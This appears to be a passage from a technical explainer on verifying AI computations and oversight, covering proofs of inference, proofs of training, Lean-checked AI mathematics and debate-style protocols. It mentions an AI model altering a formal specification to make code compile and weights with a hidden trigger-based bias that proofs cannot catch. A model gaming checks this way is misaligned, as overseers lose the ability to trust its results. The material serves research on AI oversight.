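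Babai, Fortnow and Lund used this idea to prove that MIP=NEXP, where MIP is the class of claims that several separated provers can prove to a polynomial-time verifier. In the example of the conference with 2ⁿ sessions, the provers can convince the organiser that a clash-free timetable exists, even though it is too long for anyone to read. Several provers cannot prove claims outside NEXP, because their strategies are tables of exponential length, which could serve as the certificate.

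The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of the same AI model would qualify. But they must not communicate during the questioning, and an outsider can hardly check this when one company runs both copies in its own data centre. The theorem is therefore of little help to a client dealing with a single company.

In 1992 Joe Kilian replaced the second prover with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The prover cuts the PCP into blocks and computes the fingerprint of each. It then joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. This last fingerprint is the root of a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree.

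1. The prover sends the root, typically 32 bytes.
2. The verifier chooses random places in the PCP.
3. For each place, the prover sends the block and the neighbouring fingerprints on the way up to the root.
4. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the one it received. It then checks the bits as in any PCP.

In a tree with 2³⁰ blocks, checking each place requires 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes. A cheating prover would need two different inputs with the same fingerprint to show a different block after sending the root. The protocol is therefore an argument, and its soundness depends on the hash function.

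Silvio Micali removed the conversation between prover and verifier in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2000. The prover applies a hash function to its own root and uses the result as the verifier's random choice. Anyone can check the finished argument later. But a cheating prover can keep changing the PCP slightly and trying again until the choice misses the error. If the error probability were one in a million, this would take about a million attempts, so designers have to make that probability far smaller. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable. Chen and colleagues note that descendants of Kilian's and Micali's arguments, known as SNARGs or SNARKs, are already widely used in practice.

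### Checking a calculation layer by layer

Writing a PCP for a large calculation takes a lot of work. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a protocol that keeps the honest prover's work polynomial and needs no cryptographic assumption. They called it "interactive proofs for muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, because its prover doesn't need unlimited computing power.

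The protocol applies to a circuit, which is a calculation laid out in layers of gates. Each gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer below. Each layer has a polynomial that encodes its numbers. The value of a layer's polynomial at any point is a sum over all pairs of gates in the layer below, and the sum-check protocol can check such sums.

1. The prover states the output, which is a claim about the top layer.
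2. Sum-check turns this into claims about the polynomial of the next layer down, at two random points.
3. The parties merge the two claims into one by drawing a line through the two points, much as Lund and colleagues did for permanents.
4. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, where the verifier evaluates the polynomial alone.

For a circuit with S gates, L layers and n inputs, the prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in L and log S, according to the summary in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). A circuit with a trillion gates spread evenly over 1,000 layers would need roughly 60,000 short rounds. For the verifier to save time, the circuit must have far fewer layers than gates, and its wiring must be regular enough to describe briefly. Language models meet both conditions.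 When the whole reply is already known, the circuit's depth depends mainly on the number of layers in the model and hardly on the number of tokens.

The input includes the model's weights, billions of numbers that a client doesn't have and that a company may want to keep secret. Developers therefore combine the protocol with a commitment. The company publishes a fingerprint of the weights once, and for each reply it proves the value of the weights' polynomial at the point where the layered check ends. The combined protocol is an argument, even though its sum-checks are sound against any prover.

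Some steps in a neural network, such as exponentials and square roots, are not additions or multiplications. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the usual solution. The parties fix a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

### What proofs of inference cost

Until recently, these proofs took too long for practical use. The 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a check that needs less computation, cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply this way would take about 18 days, because every new token would need its own proof. Newer systems prove the whole text at once.

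Two such systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released FlashProve, and Tomer Solberg of MoonMath released Sable. The table gives the developers' own measurements, each on a single graphics processor (GPU). The FlashProve figures come from Solberg's comparison and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

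| System and model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify | Proving time against plain inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token) | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one | 72 to 94 times |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s on one core | 50 times |
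| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 239 MiB | 27 s on one core | 45 times |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s on one core | 41 times |

The overheads in the last column have different baselines. Solberg compares Sable with his own program for running the model in integer arithmetic. He estimates that its overhead for 4,096 tokens is about 90 times when compared with ordinary 8-bit serving software, which is close to FlashProve's. At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents.

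Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM. Solberg attributes part of the difference to newer hardware, and zkLLM also hides the weights, which Sable doesn't. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would prove them in about nine seconds. Infobae also mentions a company, Attestable, that claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code.

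Xia and colleagues explain why proving remains much slower than running the model. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use 31- to 256-bit elements of a finite field. The prover must also commit to every intermediate value. These values often don't fit in the GPU's memory, so the prover has to move them back and forth or recompute them.

Verification takes less computation than proving, but 19 seconds and 135 MiB are a lot for a single chat reply. Solberg regards Sable as a tool for auditors and for models with public weights. Its proofs reveal some values from the calculation, and he estimates that about 20,000 proofs would disclose a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Infobae it handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only for models that use a fraction of their weights for each token, and doesn't cover replies in which the model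 picks tokens at random.

### The rounding problem

Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, but companies run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the software and the number of requests the hardware handles at once. Solberg points out that changing one token alters every later token. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model, in which every rounding follows a fixed rule.

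The integer version performs slightly worse than the original. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, its top-ranked next token matched that of the original Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3 percent of positions. It scored 81.8 percent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, where the original scored 83.2 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it scored 88.0 percent and the original 88.6 percent. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions in two sets of text.

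Small differences like these add up over a reply. If two versions had an independent 7 percent chance of disagreeing at each position, they would agree throughout a 100-token reply less than once in a thousand replies. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A company that wants to prove its replies exactly therefore has to serve customers the integer version.

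Das and colleagues propose a version of the layered protocol in which both parties calculate approximately. The verifier always accepts an output within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact result and almost always rejects one further away than a larger distance Δ. There is no guarantee for outputs between the two distances. A cheating prover can use the error permitted in each round to make a false claim slightly less false. Das and colleagues prevent this by working backwards from the input to choose the tolerances, so that a large error in the output stays large enough to detect at every later check. The number of digits needed grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit. The result is theoretical and doesn't yet offer an alternative to the integer systems.

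### What an accepted proof certifies

An accepted Sable proof shows that some weights match the published fingerprint, and that the specified integer function, applied to those weights, this prompt and this random seed, gives exactly this reply. The seed depends on a number that the client supplies, so the company cannot generate several replies and prove the one it prefers. The proof also covers the rule for when the reply stops. FlashProve does not check this rule, and Solberg notes that FlashProve would accept a shortened reply as complete.

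The statement contains nothing about timetables. If the model wrongly concludes that no timetable exists, the company can prove that this was the model's answer, and the organiser will correctly accept the proof. The same is true if the weights contain a hidden rule that favours a sponsor whenever a request contains a trigger, because the company can prove that the committed model produced the biased answer.

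The organiser also can't tell from a fingerprint alone which model it belongs to. Anyone can recompute Sable's fingerprint from public weights, but when the weights are secret, a client learns only that the same weights answered every request. This is still useful if an outside evaluator has tested the model that has that fingerprint. Evaluators currently can't confirm that customers get the model they tested, and Help Net Security describes using FlashProve for this.

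Software errors are another risk. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol and a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier agreed with the reference on every test, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

### Re-running random samples

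Proofs take much less computation if the verifier checks only parts of the original calculation and the prover doesn't rewrite it as a PCP or a chain of sum-checks. But without the rewriting, errors don't spread through the proof, so random checks are likely to catch a prover who changed a large part of the calculation and to miss one who changed very little.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a simple scheme of this kind. The company commits to every intermediate value in a hash tree, then reveals the values along a few random paths through the network, from the output back to the input. The verifier recomputes each value on a path from the values that feed into it. For Llama-2-7B, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and verification 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove the same inference and 2.4 seconds to verify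 it. The new scheme's proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM.

The hash tree prevents the company from changing values afterwards, but the scheme also assumes that models that behave differently have different values in many places. This is plausible when the company substitutes a smaller model, but much less so when someone has altered a few numbers to change one particular answer. The scheme therefore suits a client who makes many requests to a company that would lose more from being caught than it saves by cheating.

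Another compromise is to cryptographically prove only a random selection of whole layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests this on models from GPT-2 up to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, although the result for the largest model comes from a single run. If a company alters one layer out of 80 and has to prove eight at random, it escapes detection nine times out of ten. The main experiments derive the selection from the company's own commitment, without outside randomness, so a dishonest company could keep preparing new commitments until the selection misses the altered layer.

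*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies sampling to floating-point inference as companies run it. The company commits to the intermediate values and proves, for random blocks of the calculation, that each result is within the expected rounding error of the correct one. The guarantee depends on the fraction of the computation that is bad. If half is bad, 105 random samples all miss it with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a cheat who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds with a probability below 2⁻⁴⁰.

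With these default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song argues that typical ways of saving money, such as sending requests to a cheaper model, make nearly all of the computation bad. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would raise the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a company that has done the full computation. The scheme therefore protects clients against a company that saves on computing, but gives little protection against one that wants to manipulate a particular answer. The working prototype is still slow, taking 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, with weaker error bounds than the defaults.

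Other methods avoid proofs altogether and rely on different kinds of trust:

- **Re-execution.** A verifier repeats the inference and compares the results, allowing for rounding. As Song notes, it needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed model never have.
- **Several providers.** Two or more companies run the same model, and a referee settles disagreements by repeating a disputed step. At least one of the companies must be honest, and the calculation must be exactly reproducible.
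- **Trusted hardware.** A chip signs a statement about which program it ran. This is fast, but the client has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip.

### From one reply to a training run

A proof of training would certify that a stated procedure, applied to a committed set of data, produced the committed weights. Each training step runs the model on some examples, works backwards through the network to find how each weight affected the error, and adjusts the weights. The prover has to account for all of this and for the random choices made during training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training orders of magnitude more complex than inference.

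Researchers have proved individual training steps for small networks. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the system zkDL proves one training step of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for the system Kaizen on VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

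Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is easier to prove when it changes only a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Xia and colleagues report that one such step takes two to four minutes to prove for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a short run of 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days. If the same factor applied to the original training of a large model, a three-month run would take 250 years to prove on the same hardware.

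A complete proof of training would not show whether the data was good. Someone who adds poisoned examples before committing to the data can still give a valid proof of every training step. But the commitment would help an auditor, because the developer could no longer deny which data it used. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors can later ask for the result of any function of the committed data and weights, with a proof that the developer computed it correctly.

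Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training run by proving only how well the finished model performs. The auditor first fixes a measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how often it refuses harmful requests. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. Finally, the developer proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations, which the team measured separately. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training lasted.

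Such a score applies only to the texts the auditor chose, so a model with a hidden rule would pass unless one of those texts contained the trigger.

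## AI-written mathematics checked by proof assistants

When a model's answer is a mathematical theorem, the model can write the proof in a formal language, and a small program can check every step. This check shows that the answer is right, whereas proving that a stated model ran does not. Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use one called Lean, as Anthropic's team did for FlashProve.

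A formal proof is a certificate, so the verifier needs no coin tosses or cryptographic assumptions to check it.

### How the kernel checks a proof

Lean treats each statement as a description of what would count as a proof of it. A proof of "p and q" is a pair consisting of a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. To check a proof, Lean only has to check that an expression fits a description. Lean's kernel, which has several thousand lines of code, does this.

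For example, one proof of "if p and q, then q and p" is the function that takes a proof h of "p and q" and returns its two parts in reverse order. The kernel checks it as follows.

1. By assumption, h proves "p and q".
2. The second part of h therefore proves q, and the first part proves p.
3. The pair made of the second part and then the first part proves "q and p".
4. The whole function therefore proves "if p and q, then q and p", which matches the statement.

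If the author forgets to swap the parts, the kernel gets "p and q" in step 3 and rejects the proof.

People usually write these expressions using tactics, which are programs that search for a suitable expression, rather than by hand. AI models can now write whole proofs with tactics. The verifier doesn't need to trust the tactics or the model, because the kernel checks whatever expression they produce.

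The kernel checks the expression piece by piece, so its running time depends on the length of the formal proof, not on how hard the proof was to find. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He reportedly needed three years of Sundays to find these factors, but a computer can check the multiplication almost instantly. If a short expression requires the kernel to carry out a long calculation, the steps of that calculation add to the checking time.

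The only known proofs of some theorems are very long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue gives the same colour to some a, b and c with a² + b² = c². The proof filled 200 terabytes, even in a format made for such problems. A formal proof that no timetable exists might also be too long to write down or check.

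Soundness depends on the kernel having no bugs. The developers of Coq, another proof assistant, wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. A more capable prover might be better at finding and exploiting such bugs. A verifier can reduce this risk by also running a second, independently written kernel, since a false proof would then have to pass both.

The verifier must also look for gaps. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof and lets the file compile with only a warning. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a standard under which a proof counts only if it compiles without "sorry" and without extra axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on.

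### What OpenAI released in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the company published a 249-page manuscript together with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry". In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

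In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Those 17 hours include writing the Lean code, so checking alone took less. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, called it "apparently" solved.

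A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from the same model, with Lean versions of "many of the proofs". The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from roughly 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results have a formal proof. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of 372.

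OpenAI warned in the documentation that some of the results without a formal proof could have problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Thezvi's newsletter post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. If the mathematics had been faithfully formalized, Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

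Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI discovered the mistake in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Independent confirmation has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are more than half of the total. The article, from late November, mentions withdrawals and corrections but no manuscript that outside experts have fully confirmed. International Business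 Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that the time needed to solve the hardest satisfiability problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that the company had a Lean version one day after the model produced the proof. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams are to lead an outside review. They will need to examine the definitions too, because a formal claim about running time depends on how the Lean code defines an algorithm and a step.

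Another of the three results concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Other mathematicians cannot check the proof until the company releases it.

### An earlier case from Google DeepMind

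Google DeepMind had already combined an AI prover with Lean on problems whose answers were known. In July 2024, its system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. A second system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

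Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues have since carried out what they describe as the first large-scale evaluation of the method on open problems, reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They see formal proofs as a remedy for the unreliability of language models in mathematical research.

In the Olympiad test, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. This matters because the kernel can't check a translation.

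### The gap between specification and intent

A formal proof establishes only the specification, and a small slip in a definition can change the specification's meaning completely.

In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 12 − 15 equals 0. Suppose the organiser wants every talk to end before its speaker leaves, and writes this as "departure time minus end of talk is at least 0", using natural numbers. Every timetable satisfies this rule. A speaker who leaves at 12 could be given a talk that ends at 15, and the kernel would accept a proof that the timetable meets all the formal constraints.

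A mistake can also make the constraints too strict. If the organiser enters two contradictory rules, the agent can prove in a few lines that no timetable exists. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the real conference can't be scheduled.

Bastounis and colleagues document mistranslations between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an equation with a known function F and an unknown solution. It states that bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are enough to control the derivatives of the solution up to order m. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5 for the same kind of conclusion.

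The difference comes from the proofs. Both add up infinitely many terms, one for each frequency in F, and the sum is finite only if the terms shrink fast enough. The paper's terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which takes one more derivative. Bastounis and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in a bound on the fluid's pressure, where the Lean version depends on an additional quantity and uses a different argument.

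Both discrepancies are in intermediate steps. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean code can therefore support the main theorem without supporting the paper's argument, so a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere still has to check it by hand.

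In a smaller example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product equals −1, but the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², instead and produced a valid proof. Lean's acceptance confirmed the claim but did not reveal the error in the original argument.

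Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can solve that problem in all cases. Their claim covers an unlimited range of texts, so people can still compare one formal theorem with what they meant. To do so, they have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

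The organiser can also finalise the formal statement before the agent starts and prevent the agent from editing it, because a model that only has to make the code compile may change the statement's meaning to do so. Testing the constraints on examples helps too. If last year's timetable worked well but breaks last year's version of the rules, the rules are probably wrong.

### The limit based on Kolmogorov complexity

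A true claim may also have no formal proof, even if the specification is perfect. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies this idea to AI safety, using the following definitions.

- The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have a short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself.
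- An instance is a string x = ⟨z, y, Π⟩ that records an input z, the system's output y and a policy Π. P(x) is true if the output satisfies the policy on that input.
- A formal verifier is a theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one after another. A checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts if the proof is valid in T.

Hasan also assumes that compliant instances are common, meaning that for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ of the 2ᵐ strings of length m comply. Fewer than 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ strings have a program shorter than m − d bits, so at least one compliant instance has complexity m − d or more.

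The theorem is that T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. Suppose it could. A program could then search through T's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x in that statement. The program needs a fixed number of bits to describe T and the search, plus roughly log n bits to write down n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is little more than 10,000 bits long. But T proves only true statements, so no program of a million bits or fewer can print x, which is a contradiction. Gregory Chaitin used the same argument in 1974 for statements about K(x) alone.

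Hasan concludes that no fixed formal verifier can certify all compliant instances whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This doesn't follow for every policy, because the theorem rules out proofs of a combined statement. The part about K(x) may be the only obstacle, and a safety check doesn't need to prove that part.

Suppose the policy requires only that an 8-bit speed reading in the output stay below 128. Half of all possible records comply, so Hasan's assumption holds. Most of these records have high complexity, but a verifier can prove that each one complies by comparing two numbers. Checking a finished timetable for clashes is similarly simple, however irregular the timetable is.

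The conclusion does hold for some policies, but it follows from older work by Gödel and Turing. If a policy requires that a program never take a forbidden action, however long it runs, then no sound theory can prove every true case, so some harmless programs have no proof of harmlessness in T.

Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to each instance. But the checker in the definition already takes a proof as input, so an instance with no proof in T remains uncertified. The developer can still choose which instances to present and can design a controller whose safety is easy to prove. The machine can refuse any action that comes without a valid proof. Such a system remains sound but is less complete, because it refuses some safe actions. The theorem doesn't show how many useful actions the system would refuse.

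## When the computation depends on human judgement: proofs with one prover and an oracle

Nobody can write a definition of a good legal contract that Lean's kernel could check, because whether a clause protects the client depends on how lawyers, and ultimately a court, would read it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses this example to explain why ordinary proofs are not enough for supervising AI. A language model drafts a long contract in which every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle whether each one is. A lawyer could read all 10,000 passages of such a contract, but this would cost far too much if the developer needed the result only to grade one training example.

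Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the protocol cannot use. They represent the review as a circuit with oracle gates as well as the usual "and", "or" and "not" gates. An oracle gate sends a passage to the lawyer and outputs 1 if the lawyer approves it and 0 if not. In the simplest review, 10,000 oracle gates feed into one large "and" gate.

The prover is an AI model that claims the circuit outputs 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the model can predict the lawyer's verdicts accurately, though it may lie about them. The verifier can question a real lawyer, but the goal is to ask far fewer than 10,000 questions.

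### Why sum-check needs a formula

In the last step of the sum-check example, the verifier evaluated the polynomial for "x₁ or x₂" at 7 and 20 and got 89 modulo 101. Suppose an oracle gate O replaces the "or". The oracle has an answer for each of the four combinations of 0 and 1, but none for 7 and 20.

Exactly one polynomial with degree at most one in each variable fits the four answers. Modulo 101, its value at (7, 20) is

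13·O(0,0) + 82·O(0,1) + 69·O(1,0) + 39·O(1,1).

If the oracle behaves like "or", this again gives 89, but the verifier needs all four answers to calculate it. For a passage written in 1,000 bits, the same calculation would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ verdicts. The lawyer can't supply the value directly either, because each bit of a text must be 0 or 1, so there is no text with a 7 or a 20 for the lawyer to judge. The prover could state a value, but the verifier couldn't check it.

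The proofs behind the PCP theorem and MIP=NEXP have the same problem, since they also turn the computation into polynomials.

### What a single prover cannot do

A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser described an oracle and showed that, when every party can use it, some claims in coNP have no interactive proof. This was one reason theorists expected little of interactive proofs before sum-check. Fortnow and Sipser's result applies to protocols that treat part of the computation as a black box. Sum-check avoids this limit because it works with the formula itself.

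The obstacle remains for computations that do contain a black box, because IP=PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false in this setting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 1994 papers for this, one by Richard Chang and colleagues and one by Fortnow. Chang's group proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every oracle whose answers are random.

The alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute concludes that an interactive proof result must relativise to matter for AI safety. Chen and colleagues quote this claim and start from it. The reasoning is that people can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a circuit or ask them about elements of a finite field.

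Suppose the lawyer would approve all 10,000 passages, and an honest prover convinces a verifier who asks q questions. For at least one passage, the probability that the verifier asks about it is at most q/10,000. Now replace the lawyer with one who would reject only that passage. A cheating prover can send the same messages the honest prover would have sent about the first lawyer. The verifier sees a difference only if it asks about the rejected passage, so it accepts the false claim with probability at least 1 − q/10,000. To reject the claim at least half the time, it has to ask at least 5,000 questions. Cryptography doesn't help, because the cheating prover doesn't need to break any code or do more work than an honest one.

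Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved more generally, in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, that no succinct argument in the random oracle model (ROM) can prove the correctness of computations that themselves query the oracle. In this idealised model, which cryptographers often use to analyse arguments built from hash functions, the oracle is a random function that every party can query. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition. If a computation makes many queries and its output depends on every answer being correct, the verifier would have to check every answer and would save no work.

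In practice, developers can prove computations that contain a hash function because a real hash function has published code that they can write out as ordinary gates. A lawyer's judgement has no such code. Someone could train a model to imitate the lawyer and prove that model's calculations with a system like Sable, but the proof would establish only the model's output, which could differ from the lawyer's judgement.

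These impossibility results also assume that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. Human verdicts are more regular, since a lawyer who approves a clause will usually approve a near copy of it. A protocol might exploit such regularities, but its designers would have to state them precisely enough to prove soundness.

### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. With 10,000 answers and ε = 1 percent, changing any 100 answers would leave the output the same.

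The definition must also cover questions that depend on earlier answers. For example, a lawyer who calls a clause ambiguous might next have to look at the definitions it refers to, so changing the first verdict changes which questions come later. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the oracle gates into levels, where a question can depend only on answers from lower levels. An opponent may alter some answers at the first level. The circuit then computes the second-level questions from the altered answers, the oracle answers those questions truthfully, and the opponent may alter some of these answers too. The computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same under every such attack with at most εℓ alterations in total, where ℓ is the number of oracle gates.

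### When the questions don't depend on earlier answers

The simplest protocol handles computations in which all questions follow directly from the input, such as one question for each passage of the contract. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, which Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson introduced in 2013. In such a proof, the verifier reads only a few places in a long input and has to reject only inputs that are far from every acceptable one.

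1. The prover runs the whole review and obtains a list of all questions and answers.
2. The prover and verifier run a proof of proximity for the claim that this list makes the circuit output 1. At the end, the verifier knows which few entries it needs to read.
3. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to the lawyer, compares the answers, and completes the proof of proximity.
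4. The prover uses the layered protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to show that these are the questions the circuit really asks at those places.

If the claim is false, the true list makes the circuit output 0. By robustness, every list that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of its entries does too. The true list is therefore far from every acceptable list, and the verifier in the proof of proximity almost always rejects it.

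The prover could try to invent entries to suit the places the verifier chooses, as it could with a PCP kept on its server. The verifier can prevent this without a second prover or a hash tree, because it checks the answers with the lawyer and the questions with the layered protocol. Only entries from the true list can pass. The whole protocol is an interactive proof rather than an argument.

### Follow-up questions and checksums

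Step 4 fails if the questions depend on earlier answers, because the calculation that produces the questions then contains oracle gates. An obvious repair is to work backwards. For a review with two levels, the prover would give a second proof of proximity, showing that the second-level questions follow from the list of first-level answers.

But a proof of proximity shows only that *some* list close to the true one leads to those questions. There may be many such lists, each with different follow-up questions, and the prover could choose among them after learning which places the verifier will read. The first proof of proximity is sound only if its input was fixed beforehand.

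Chen and colleagues solve this by having the prover send a checksum of each level's list at the start. No two different lists close to the true one have the same checksum. The prover may still choose a slightly false list, but after sending the checksum, it can't switch to another nearby list.

For example, a lawyer's seven yes-or-no verdicts can be given a three-bit checksum by writing the positions of the "yes" verdicts in binary and adding them without carrying. If the lawyer says yes at positions 1, 3 and 4, the checksum is 001 + 011 + 100 = 110. Changing the verdict at position 5 makes it 011 instead, and changing the one at position 2 makes it 100. The true list and the seven lists that differ from it in one place all have different checksums, so three bits are enough to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues use Reed–Solomon codes, which can handle many changes at once.

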